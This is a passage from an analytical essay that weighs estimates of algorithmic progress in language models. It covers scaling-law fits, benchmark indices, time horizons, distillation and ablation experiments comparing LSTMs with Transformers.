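The leading models have identical losses in both histories. A researcher who assumes an exponent of 0.05 will conclude that algorithms improved 2× a year, while one who assumes 0.075 will conclude that they did not improve. An exponent of 0.02 fits equally well and implies progress of 45× a year. If compute is assumed to help less, more of the improvement must be attributed to the passage of time, and more compute would be needed to match each unit of improvement.

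Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried an equation with total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data. The fitted exponent was 0.004, and the estimated doubling time for effective compute was one to five months. They rejected the equation mainly because it treats a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as equal to a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

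In the real record, developers trained models of different sizes in the same year, so the problem is less severe than in the table. Only this variation within a year can separate the effect of compute from that of the date, and developers' choices may have distorted it. The variation is V in Whitfill's formula, and if V is small, even a little selection produces a large bias.

Including runs of different sizes doesn't solve the problem if the equation has only one exponent. Suppose the record also includes models from before year 0, built with an older design whose exponent is 0.05. The fitted exponent will then fall somewhere between 0.05 and 0.075. After year 0 the leading models improve faster than this exponent predicts, and the difference is counted in the yearly trend. A researcher would attribute it to a stream of new ideas, although it came from scaling up the design introduced in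 year 0. Ho acknowledges in the newsletter that statistical estimates of this kind tend to assume that gains don't depend on scale.

Finding better algorithms might also depend on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. They assume, but do not test, that in the long run the growth rate of algorithmic quality is proportional to the growth rate of compute for experiments. If that compute grew half as fast, algorithmic progress would eventually be half as fast, even if every innovation helped equally at all scales. Seeing compute growth and algorithmic progress slow together would therefore not be enough to confirm the scale-dependent account.

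They do offer a partial way around the identification problem, which is to estimate the benefit of compute within families of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their outcome was the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. (They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.)

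A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after giving each family its own starting level on each benchmark. Adjusting for how well each model divided its compute between parameters and data raised this to 95%. The slope gives an estimate of about 3.5× a year for algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also fits within families for its capability index, and warns that pooling models from different dates makes compute look more useful and algorithmic progress look slower.

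The broad-gains account predicts these similar slopes. However, both families are Transformers from 2024, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive, especially as the curves level off somewhat at the top.

### Tests for a change of slope

Researchers can also let the slope change and see whether the data support it. Ho and colleagues tried an equation in which progress came only from exponents that changed smoothly over time. It predicted the loss of held-out models about as badly as equations with no algorithmic progress. When they allowed both changing exponents and the usual yearly gains, the yearly gains dominated, so they concluded that progress through the exponents was negligible.

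That conclusion is too strong when applied to a sudden change in 2017, because a smooth drift would describe such a change poorly. The paper also included a more suitable equation, with one set of exponents for Transformers and another for all other designs. In the preprint, this equation's lowest prediction error was slightly higher than the preferred equation's (0.0501 against 0.0486). In the conference version it was lower (0.0438 against 0.0468), although the text still reports that the preferred equation did better.

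This is only weak evidence of a steeper slope. The preferred equation does not distinguish Transformers from other models, and the alternative distinguishes them only through the exponents. Different exponents could improve the fit even if Transformers saved the same amount of compute at every scale. A proper test would compare an equation that gives Transformers separate exponents with one that gives them a separate constant.

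Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested for a change of slope in more recent models, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models, which use a lot of extra compute when answering, because they had no data on that compute. They measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers). They modeled this score using training compute, a constant for each of three periods, and a constant for each major developer or group of smaller ones.

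In Mertens and colleagues' main regression, ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. The constant is 0.69 higher for the last period than for the first, which is equivalent to 7.5× more compute, or about 3.5× a year between the midpoints of the two periods. This doesn't look like a steady trend, because the constant is already 0.70 higher in the middle period, so all of the gain came between the first period and the second. Among major developers alone, the gain is only about 2.2×, and Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero.

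Mertens and colleagues found that scaling explained most of the progress at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute grew almost 5,000-fold and the log-odds rose by 2.5. Scaling contributed 2.9 and shared algorithmic progress contributed 0.7. These add up to more than 2.5 because Llama 2 70B did better than its developer's usual efficiency would predict and GPT-4.5 did worse. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, but scaling remained the main source of frontier progress when the team dropped all models with such estimates.

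Algorithms mattered more for reaching an existing level with less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model, and the 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train that larger model.

The results also bear on Whitfill's argument. Even among major developers, and after adjusting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Differences in tuning and specialisation probably account for some of this gap, but quality clearly varies greatly at any given date. The evidence on the direction of selection is mixed. All ten major developers were more efficient than the small ones and also tend to train larger models, which suggests positive selection. But across developers, those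 with larger models appeared somewhat less efficient, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

For the slope test, Mertens and colleagues let the effect of compute differ between periods:

| Period | Effect of 10× compute on log-odds | Change from first period | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022–Sep 2023 | 0.642 | – | – |
| Oct 2023–Jun 2024 | 0.770 | +0.128 | 0.169 |
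| Jul 2024–Mar 2025 | 0.802 | +0.160 | 0.193 |

Both changes are positive, as the scale-dependent account predicts for a period with new scale-dependent innovations, but neither is statistically significant. Mertens and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a meaningful shift.

The test had little power to detect a change in the slope. The 95% interval for the last change runs from about −0.22 to 0.54, so the slope could have fallen by a third or risen by more than 80%. The central estimate, a rise from 0.642 to 0.802, is itself substantial and would give a compute-equivalent gain that grows about 1.6× with each tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM and Transformer exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply about 1.9×, which would require the slope in this regression to rise by 0.25. With a standard error of 0.193, the test would detect a change that large only about one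 time in four.

The sample also contains less information than its size suggests, because 770 of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues generally assigned each version its base model's training data. The relationship between compute and log-odds may not be linear. Among major developers' models, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. If developers moved toward larger models over time, this flattening could hide a real improvement in slope.

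Even a precise null result after 2022 would be only weak evidence about whether the benefits of the Transformer, introduced in 2017, depended on scale. Almost all the models in the sample are Transformers, and the Chinchilla paper came out in March 2022, seven months before the sample begins. The sample therefore starts after both of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues consider scale-dependent. If the Transformer made the slope steeper, the estimate of 0.642 already includes that advantage, and the regression attributes it to scaling. A null result would be evidence against newer scale-dependent innovations, and would suggest that the gains since 2022 came from better data or from methods that help at every scale.

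## How the answer changes with the benchmark

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to predict Wikipedia articles and similar text equally well halved every eight months, a gain of about 3× a year. Since 2022, developers have put much of their effort into other work, such as teaching models to follow instructions and to reason before they answer. That work raises scores on tests of ability but may not improve the prediction of Wikipedia text at all. Estimates based on such tests range from about 3× to 60× a year. Some of that range comes from the skills tested, but much of it comes from the choice of models and years, and from compute that the estimates leave out.

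### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long-run trends because good models soon reach the top of it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

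score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the vision study. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of pronoun puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1.

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a difference of only ten points. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score 23% and 88%. Some models were tested on both easy and hard benchmarks, and their scores make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI publishes and updates a rescaled version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

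To turn capability into compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues used

C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimates of k within three families of Meta's Llama models average 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

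Record capability rose by 0.55 units a year. The 0.25 units that b does not explain would require compute to grow about 4.5× a year, which is close to the actual growth of frontier training runs. By this estimate, software contributed slightly more than half of frontier progress. Mertens and colleagues gave scaling the larger share, but they left out reasoning models.

The 6× is fragile because k sits in the denominator of an exponent. The first two Llama families have a k of 0.18 and 0.20, which give 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 has 0.12, which gives 20×, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why it was so low. They also tried other methods on the same index:

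| Method | Saving per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, models with record capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from Llama families, models with record efficiency | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models, models with record capability | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Cheapest models at a fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The benchmarks are the same in every row, yet the central estimates differ by a factor of seven. The 2.7× estimate is probably too low because it pools models from different dates. Compute also increased over time, so the regression can't easily separate the effects of the two.

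### Lines on a graph

The last row uses the simplest method, which Epoch AI's newsletter calls "lines on a graph". A researcher picks a capability level and plots the first model to reach it, then each later model that reaches it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these points is the rate of progress.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. A weighted mean of the slopes gave 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title, and the median gave 16×.

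The weighted mean depends heavily on two of the nine capability levels that counted towards it. Six levels had rates between 9× and 26× a year, and the other three had rates of 70×, 210× and about 30,000×. Leaving out the 30,000× level lowers the mean to 25×, and leaving out the 210× level as well lowers it to 17×, almost the same as the median.

The 30,000× line covers less than seven months. It starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher points out that nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week.

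Ho, Denain and colleagues give an even more extreme example. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which had similar performance and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall fivefold each month, or by a factor of 5¹² (about 244 million) each year.

Small errors in the compute estimates then change the rate enormously. If GPT-5 had used 2.5 times less compute than Grok 4 instead of five times less, the rate would be about 60,000× a year, and if it had used ten times less, a trillion× a year. Steady progress of 3× a year would reduce the compute needed by only about 9% in a month. The fivefold gap therefore mostly reflects a difference in how efficiently two companies trained their models in the same summer. Lines that span two years are less sensitive to such differences,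 but few capability levels have lines that long.

One critic of Scher's post suspected that two models trained with a lot of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the result. Scher removed both and got a mean of 44× with almost the same median, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remain, including that later models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks and often use much more computation per answer. A missing model can also change the slope of a trend line. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it has no reliable compute estimate, so the line starts at Grok 3 instead.

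Scher and the critic disagreed more about the method than about their forecasts. Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach one capability level would fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate is also 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Comparing two models from Alibaba avoids the differences between companies. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about 11 times less training compute and scored higher. That is equivalent to a reduction in training compute of about 47× a year. However, the newer model reasons at length, and it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole reduction, because the base models, before any training for chat or reasoning, were about equal.

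### Time horizons and the choice of years

Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year from METR's time horizons for software tasks. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is 3.3× a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. If that relationship holds, effective compute would have had to grow nearly 14× a year to produce the observed growth in horizons. Actual training compute grew about 4× a year, so they attribute the remaining 3.5× to algorithms, with a 95% interval of 2× to 37×.

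The two studies agree about the effect of compute, although this result seems to conflict with the 20× that Ho, Denain and colleagues got from Llama 3.1. They also fitted a conversion from their index to time horizons, in which one unit of capability makes the horizon about 40 times longer. With that conversion and the Llama 3.1 value of k, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, as in the other study.

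The studies' answers differ mainly because they use different estimates of how fast the frontier moved. On the index, which covers models from 2023 onward, the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, which converts to horizons that grow 7.6× a year. Replacing the 3.3× in Whitfill and colleagues' calculation with this figure raises their answer from 3.5× to more than 20×. The choice of years probably explains much of the gap.

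Progress appears to have sped up. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best fit to their index has a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. If compute contributed a steady 0.25 units a year, algorithmic progress went from about 1.8× a year to about 13×. The break alone is not strong evidence, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But METR's time horizons also began growing faster at about the same time. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) reports that, after METR revised its tasks, horizons were growing about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024.

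With growth of 10× a year, Whitfill and colleagues' calculation would give about 40×. I would not treat that figure as a rate of invention, because most compute estimates leave out reinforcement learning, so the calculation counts its growth as algorithmic progress. According to the post, the pace should slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

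### Reasoning models and the cost of an answer

Reasoning models learn, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from this training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute (the compute for the main run on general text) for OpenAI's GPT models. According to the curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several models and benchmarks, the gain ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

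Reasoning gives a one-time gain, equal to about two years of progress at 3× a year, but the size of the gain depends on the benchmark. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times larger on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning barely helped on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, where models guess the location of a photograph. Ho and Berg suggest that mathematics benefits more because developers can check the answers automatically and use the results for training.

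The gain also includes the benefit of longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10–20 times more in its extended thinking mode, and Ho and Berg attribute about half of its gain, on a log scale, to this. Training compute does not include the compute used to generate those extra tokens.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the price of completing a benchmark at a given score has fallen. The researchers calculated each model's price by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest token price on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They based the estimate only on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on the mock AIME.

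Some of that decline came from competition and cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used only open-weight models, which any company can host. They then divided the rate of decline by the yearly improvement in hardware prices, which left 3.2× a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3× on the mock AIME. These estimates depend on the choice of models. They exclude models that an earlier model had beaten, which favours models that improved. With all open-weight models included, the GPQA Diamond figure is 0.85×, which means no measurable progress.

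*The Price of Progress* also measures a different saving from the other studies. A developer can make answers cheaper by training a smaller network on more text, without saving any training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that the 3× figure from *The Price of Progress* closely matches the loss-based estimate and Amodei's guess of about 4×. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the three figures describe the price of an answer, the compute needed to predict text and a company's overall efficiency, respectively.

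| Source | Measure | Saving | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index of 38 benchmarks | 6× a year | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× (median) or 57× (mean) a year | 2–200× around an overall estimate of 20× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5× a year | 2–37× |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | 2–5× a year | – |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of GPQA Diamond | 3.2× a year | 1.5–6.8× |
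| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of mock AIME | 3.3× a year | 1.4–7.9× |
| Ho and Berg | Mathematics and science tests | About 10×, once | 1–100× |

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher estimates catch-up progress, which researchers can observe directly. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because it requires knowing how well older methods would have done with today's largest budgets. The estimates based on k or on a time-horizon slope are attempts to infer this by extrapolating from families of models.

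Catch-up can be faster because the first developer to reach a capability may have used more resources than necessary, and its success shows others that the goal is achievable. Later developers can also use the first developer's model to train their own through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher".

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a model distilled from Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the compute to train, but training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore reduces compute more than thirtyfold for a developer who already has access to BERT, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to build the first model as good as BERT.

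This matters most to companies with small budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If such companies keep pace by distilling, a trend line fitted to their models shows how fast capabilities spread but gives little evidence of how fast the leaders' own methods improve.

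Ho, Denain and colleagues removed known distilled models from their main analysis. Scher objects that future developers will be able to learn from existing models, so an estimate of catch-up should include distilled models. Scher is right about catch-up, but including them makes the result a poor measure of algorithmic invention. Removing them made little difference to the index estimate, which was about 5× a year with distilled models and 6× without. However, companies often do not disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the main sample.

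The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b has the same problem. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes "large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning", and the total leaves out the teacher's compute. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation also gives 3.6 billion active parameters per token, against GPT-3's 175 billion, so for the same training compute gpt-oss-20b must have trained on about 49 times as much text, or some 15 trillion tokens. The yearly 2–5× figure therefore combines the effects of distillation, a mixture-of-experts design and the move away from oversized models that began with Chinchilla, and cannot be used to separate the three accounts of progress.

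Distillation does not explain every large gain. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online reply in this debate, compares three model families on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Each family used one training recipe at several model sizes, and the reply finds a saving of more than 10× without distillation or synthetic data.

Other compute is also left uncounted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Scher thinks that post-training (everything after the main run on general text) took less than 10% of the compute for most models in the sample, but names Grok 4 as an exception. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's use of less training compute than GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training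 on a smaller model. If the uncounted share grows over time, estimates of algorithmic progress will be too high. Suppose a new model matches last year's with a third of the counted compute, but uses an equal amount for uncounted post-training, while last year's model used none. The true saving is then 1.5×, not 3×.

### Training aimed at the test

Developers can also raise a score by training for a particular benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by dividing recent benchmarks into those on which a leading developer had published a score and those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

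They call this difference small, but when k is 0.168, a gain of 0.12 units has about the same effect as doubling compute. The advantage would affect the yearly rate only if it changed over time. If it had grown from zero to 0.12 units over two years, removing it would lower their main estimate from 6× to about 4× a year, a modest correction compared with the other uncertainties.

Benchmarks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the score a good model can reach with a given pre-training budget. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. IFEval therefore leaves little room to measure further progress at that budget.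 MATH leaves more, but mathematics is also where Zhang and colleagues checked for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data.

Even the ranking of the best models depends on which skill is tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A high benchmark score also does not guarantee that a model will succeed at work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November test of six models on the organisation's own tasks. Not even the two models that then led the index met its standard for an employee, and neither did the other four.

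### Does the saving grow with scale?

Scale-dependent innovations would raise k, because they increase the benefit of additional compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues hold k fixed and let only b rise, so their main estimate assumes that the saving is the same at every scale. They say they have too little data to test this assumption.

Their direct comparisons of models with similar training compute offer a rough check. The median yearly gain in capability was 0.3 units for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.5 for those trained with up to 10²⁵, and 0.4 above that. If most progress depended on scale, the gains should be larger at higher compute, and these medians don't rise steadily. But the groups overlap and contain as few as three models, so a real trend could easily be hidden.

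Prices show a clearer pattern. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of 1.7. They suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. Among open-weight models, mixtures of experts were the best value at moderate and high prices, while dense models remained better value at the lowest prices. This is consistent with a scale-dependent advantage, but the mixtures of experts were often newer and may also have had better data. Scher's compute estimates show no comparable pattern across capability levels.

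Reasoning training may be another scale-dependent innovation. Epoch AI suggests that it would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very useful at the scale of GPT-4. Slopes from the Llama families cannot capture this because those models had no reasoning training. However, Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scaling up an existing design cannot easily explain that improvement. Epoch AI considers better data the more likely cause, though growth in uncounted reinforcement learning could also have contributed.

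## Experiments that retrain old and new designs

Researchers who train both the old design and the new one can keep constant most of what varies between published models: the training text, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the test and the way of counting compute. But few groups outside the large companies can afford hundreds of big training runs, so the networks in these experiments are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than GPT-3.

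Gundlach and colleagues ran the experiments that bear most directly on the dispute. They used ablations on one small Transformer to measure how much compute individual inventions save, then trained old and new designs at many sizes to see whether the saving changes with size. Forethought quotes figures from the first version of their paper, some of which changed slightly in the November 2026 revision.

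### Removing one improvement at a time

For the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older counterpart. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and trained each on 20 tokens per parameter. They then compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. Models with that loss are very weak, giving the correct token a probability of about one in 200.

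| Component | Older version | Newer version | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of normalisation | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | Cosine decay | Under 1.05× |

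Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass through the network, which keeps training stable. The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. SGD uses the same step size for every parameter, while AdamW adapts the step size to each one. Position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens. The activation function is a non-linear operation inside each layer.

The optimiser result shows how much the measured gain from a new method depends on how carefully researchers tune the old one. SGD did very badly with batches of more than 128 sequences. It came within 1.67× of AdamW only after Gundlach and colleagues used small batches and high momentum (each step keeps most of the previous step's direction), as another group had recently recommended for SGD. With ordinary settings, AdamW's advantage would have looked much larger. Gundlach and colleagues noticed a similar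 pattern in the literature, where papers that introduce a technique report larger gains than later papers that use it as a baseline.

Estimates for rotary encoding also vary, from 10–30% in one earlier study to 70% in another. Gundlach and colleagues expect its value to depend on passage length, since its inventors designed it partly for long passages.

None of the savings in the table reaches 2×, so they support the broad-gains account only if they still multiply in combination.

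### Why single gains overstate the total

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a Retro Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, which combines the older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate reductions in compute predicts that the modern Transformer should need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. Compared with an LSTM, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, while the product of the individual steps was 21.7.

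They explain the shortfall by comparing it to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit that engine, so an engineer who judged the modern engine by this test would overrate it. Similarly, developers have chosen the rest of a modern Transformer to work with the component that an ablation removes.

The compute a component saves depends on the rest of the design, so no single figure is its true value. Suppose a design with two new components reaches the target loss with 1 unit of compute. It needs 2 units if either component is reverted and 2.2 if both are. Ablating the components one at a time would show a 2× saving for each, which multiplies to 4×, although together they save only 2.2×. Adding just one of them to the old design would show a saving of 1.1×.

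The evidence for this interaction is weaker than it appears, because the second comparison mostly repeats the first. The predicted 21.7× is the same 3.55× multiplied by a saving of about 6× for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and the measured total falls short of the product by a factor of 2.7 in both cases.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how one reads the results. Gundlach and colleagues took the 1.33× and 7.9× from lines fitted to many runs, but they report in a footnote that the individual training curves give 2.7× and 5.9×. With these figures, the 2.7× saving is not far below the predicted 3.55×, and most of the interaction disappears. The training curves may be the better guide at this loss, because a modern Transformer reaches 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, while the lines, at least in the first version of the paper, were fitted to points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

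At the scale of these training curves, the switch from the LSTM to the 2017 Transformer saves only about 2.2× (5.9 divided by 2.7), which is less than the four later refinements save together. If the Transformer is responsible for most of the progress since 2012, its advantage must be much greater in larger runs.

### Training the designs at many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues measured that growth by training three families of models: LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. All the models trained on C4, a public collection of web pages, using GPT-2's tokenizer and 128-token sequences. Each trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run would end before its compute-optimal point.

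A poorly chosen learning rate could create a false difference in slope, for example if it suited small LSTMs but not large ones. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate separately for each family. At each of eleven model sizes, they made short trial runs with eight learning rates, fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then fitted a curve relating the best rate to model size and used it to set the rate for every full run.

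From the full runs, they took the lowest loss that any model in a family had reached at each level of compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to what remained:

| Design | Scaling exponent | Fall in reducible loss from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |

The LSTM's line is clearly flatter. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Forethought calls these experiments good evidence that scale-dependent algorithms are very important.

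The 29× figure probably depends on a short extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, but the LSTM's fitted line does not reach a loss of 4.4 until roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP of LSTM compute, the fitted lines are about a factor of 14 apart. That is twice the factor of 7 that the same lines give at a loss of 5.3, so the gap does grow among the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, but by less than the rise from 7.9× to 29×.

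The two Transformers have almost the same slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements since 2017 as scale-invariant, which is a reasonable approximation. Taken literally, exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 imply a saving that grows by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute and roughly doubles over eight such increases. The LSTM's exponent implies a saving that grows by 90% with each tenfold increase.

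However, they tested the four refinements only together, so one whose value grows with scale could be offsetting another whose value shrinks. When they tested the optimiser separately, SGD and AdamW had nearly the same slope, although training with SGD was less stable and its curve bent slightly at the start.

The choice of 1.9 for the irreducible loss could affect the slopes, because subtracting a larger constant makes every line steeper, especially at low losses. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tried estimating the constant as part of the fit, and it came out close to 1.9 for all three families. They also imposed other values between 1.6 and 2.2, which changed the exponents relatively little. Other researchers' estimates for web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0.

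The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, much smaller than the difference of 0.026 between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. But this error measures only how closely the points follow a line. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the larger uncertainties about tuning, irreducible loss and data.

### Earlier comparisons of slopes

Before these experiments, the usual view was that a better design moves the line down without making it steeper. Much of the support came from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), in which Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of the same datasets. Two kinds of recurrent language model, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network, had almost identical exponents of about 0.066. Changing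 the optimiser from SGD to Adam (the forerunner of AdamW) lowered the loss by about 5% at every dataset size and hardly changed the slope. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that affected the exponent.

The experiments did not include the Transformer, which had appeared only months before, and all the language models were recurrent. The exponents describe how loss falls with more data, not with more compute, and two designs can have the same data exponent but different compute exponents. LSTMs with two and four layers had the same data exponent, but the best model size grew faster with data for the four-layer version. If compute is proportional to model size times data, training on ten times the text takes about 49 times the compute with two layers and 60 times with four. The four-layer LSTM therefore needs a larger increase in compute for the same improvement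 in loss, and it falls further behind as budgets grow.

In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared three designs: an ordinary Transformer, a decoder-only Transformer, and a hybrid that used a Transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. A single data exponent of 0.285 fitted all three well.

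The fitted constants imply that the hybrid needed only about 8% more sentences than the ordinary Transformer when the amount of data limited performance. This is evidence against a steeper slope for the Transformer, but it is limited because the hybrid still used a Transformer to read its input. The models also stayed the same size while the data grew, so the experiment did not measure how either design uses more compute. Bansal and colleagues fitted one shared exponent and judged that it described the data closely, which is a less demanding test than estimating separate exponents and comparing them. They caution in a footnote that the finding may not extend to very different architectures.

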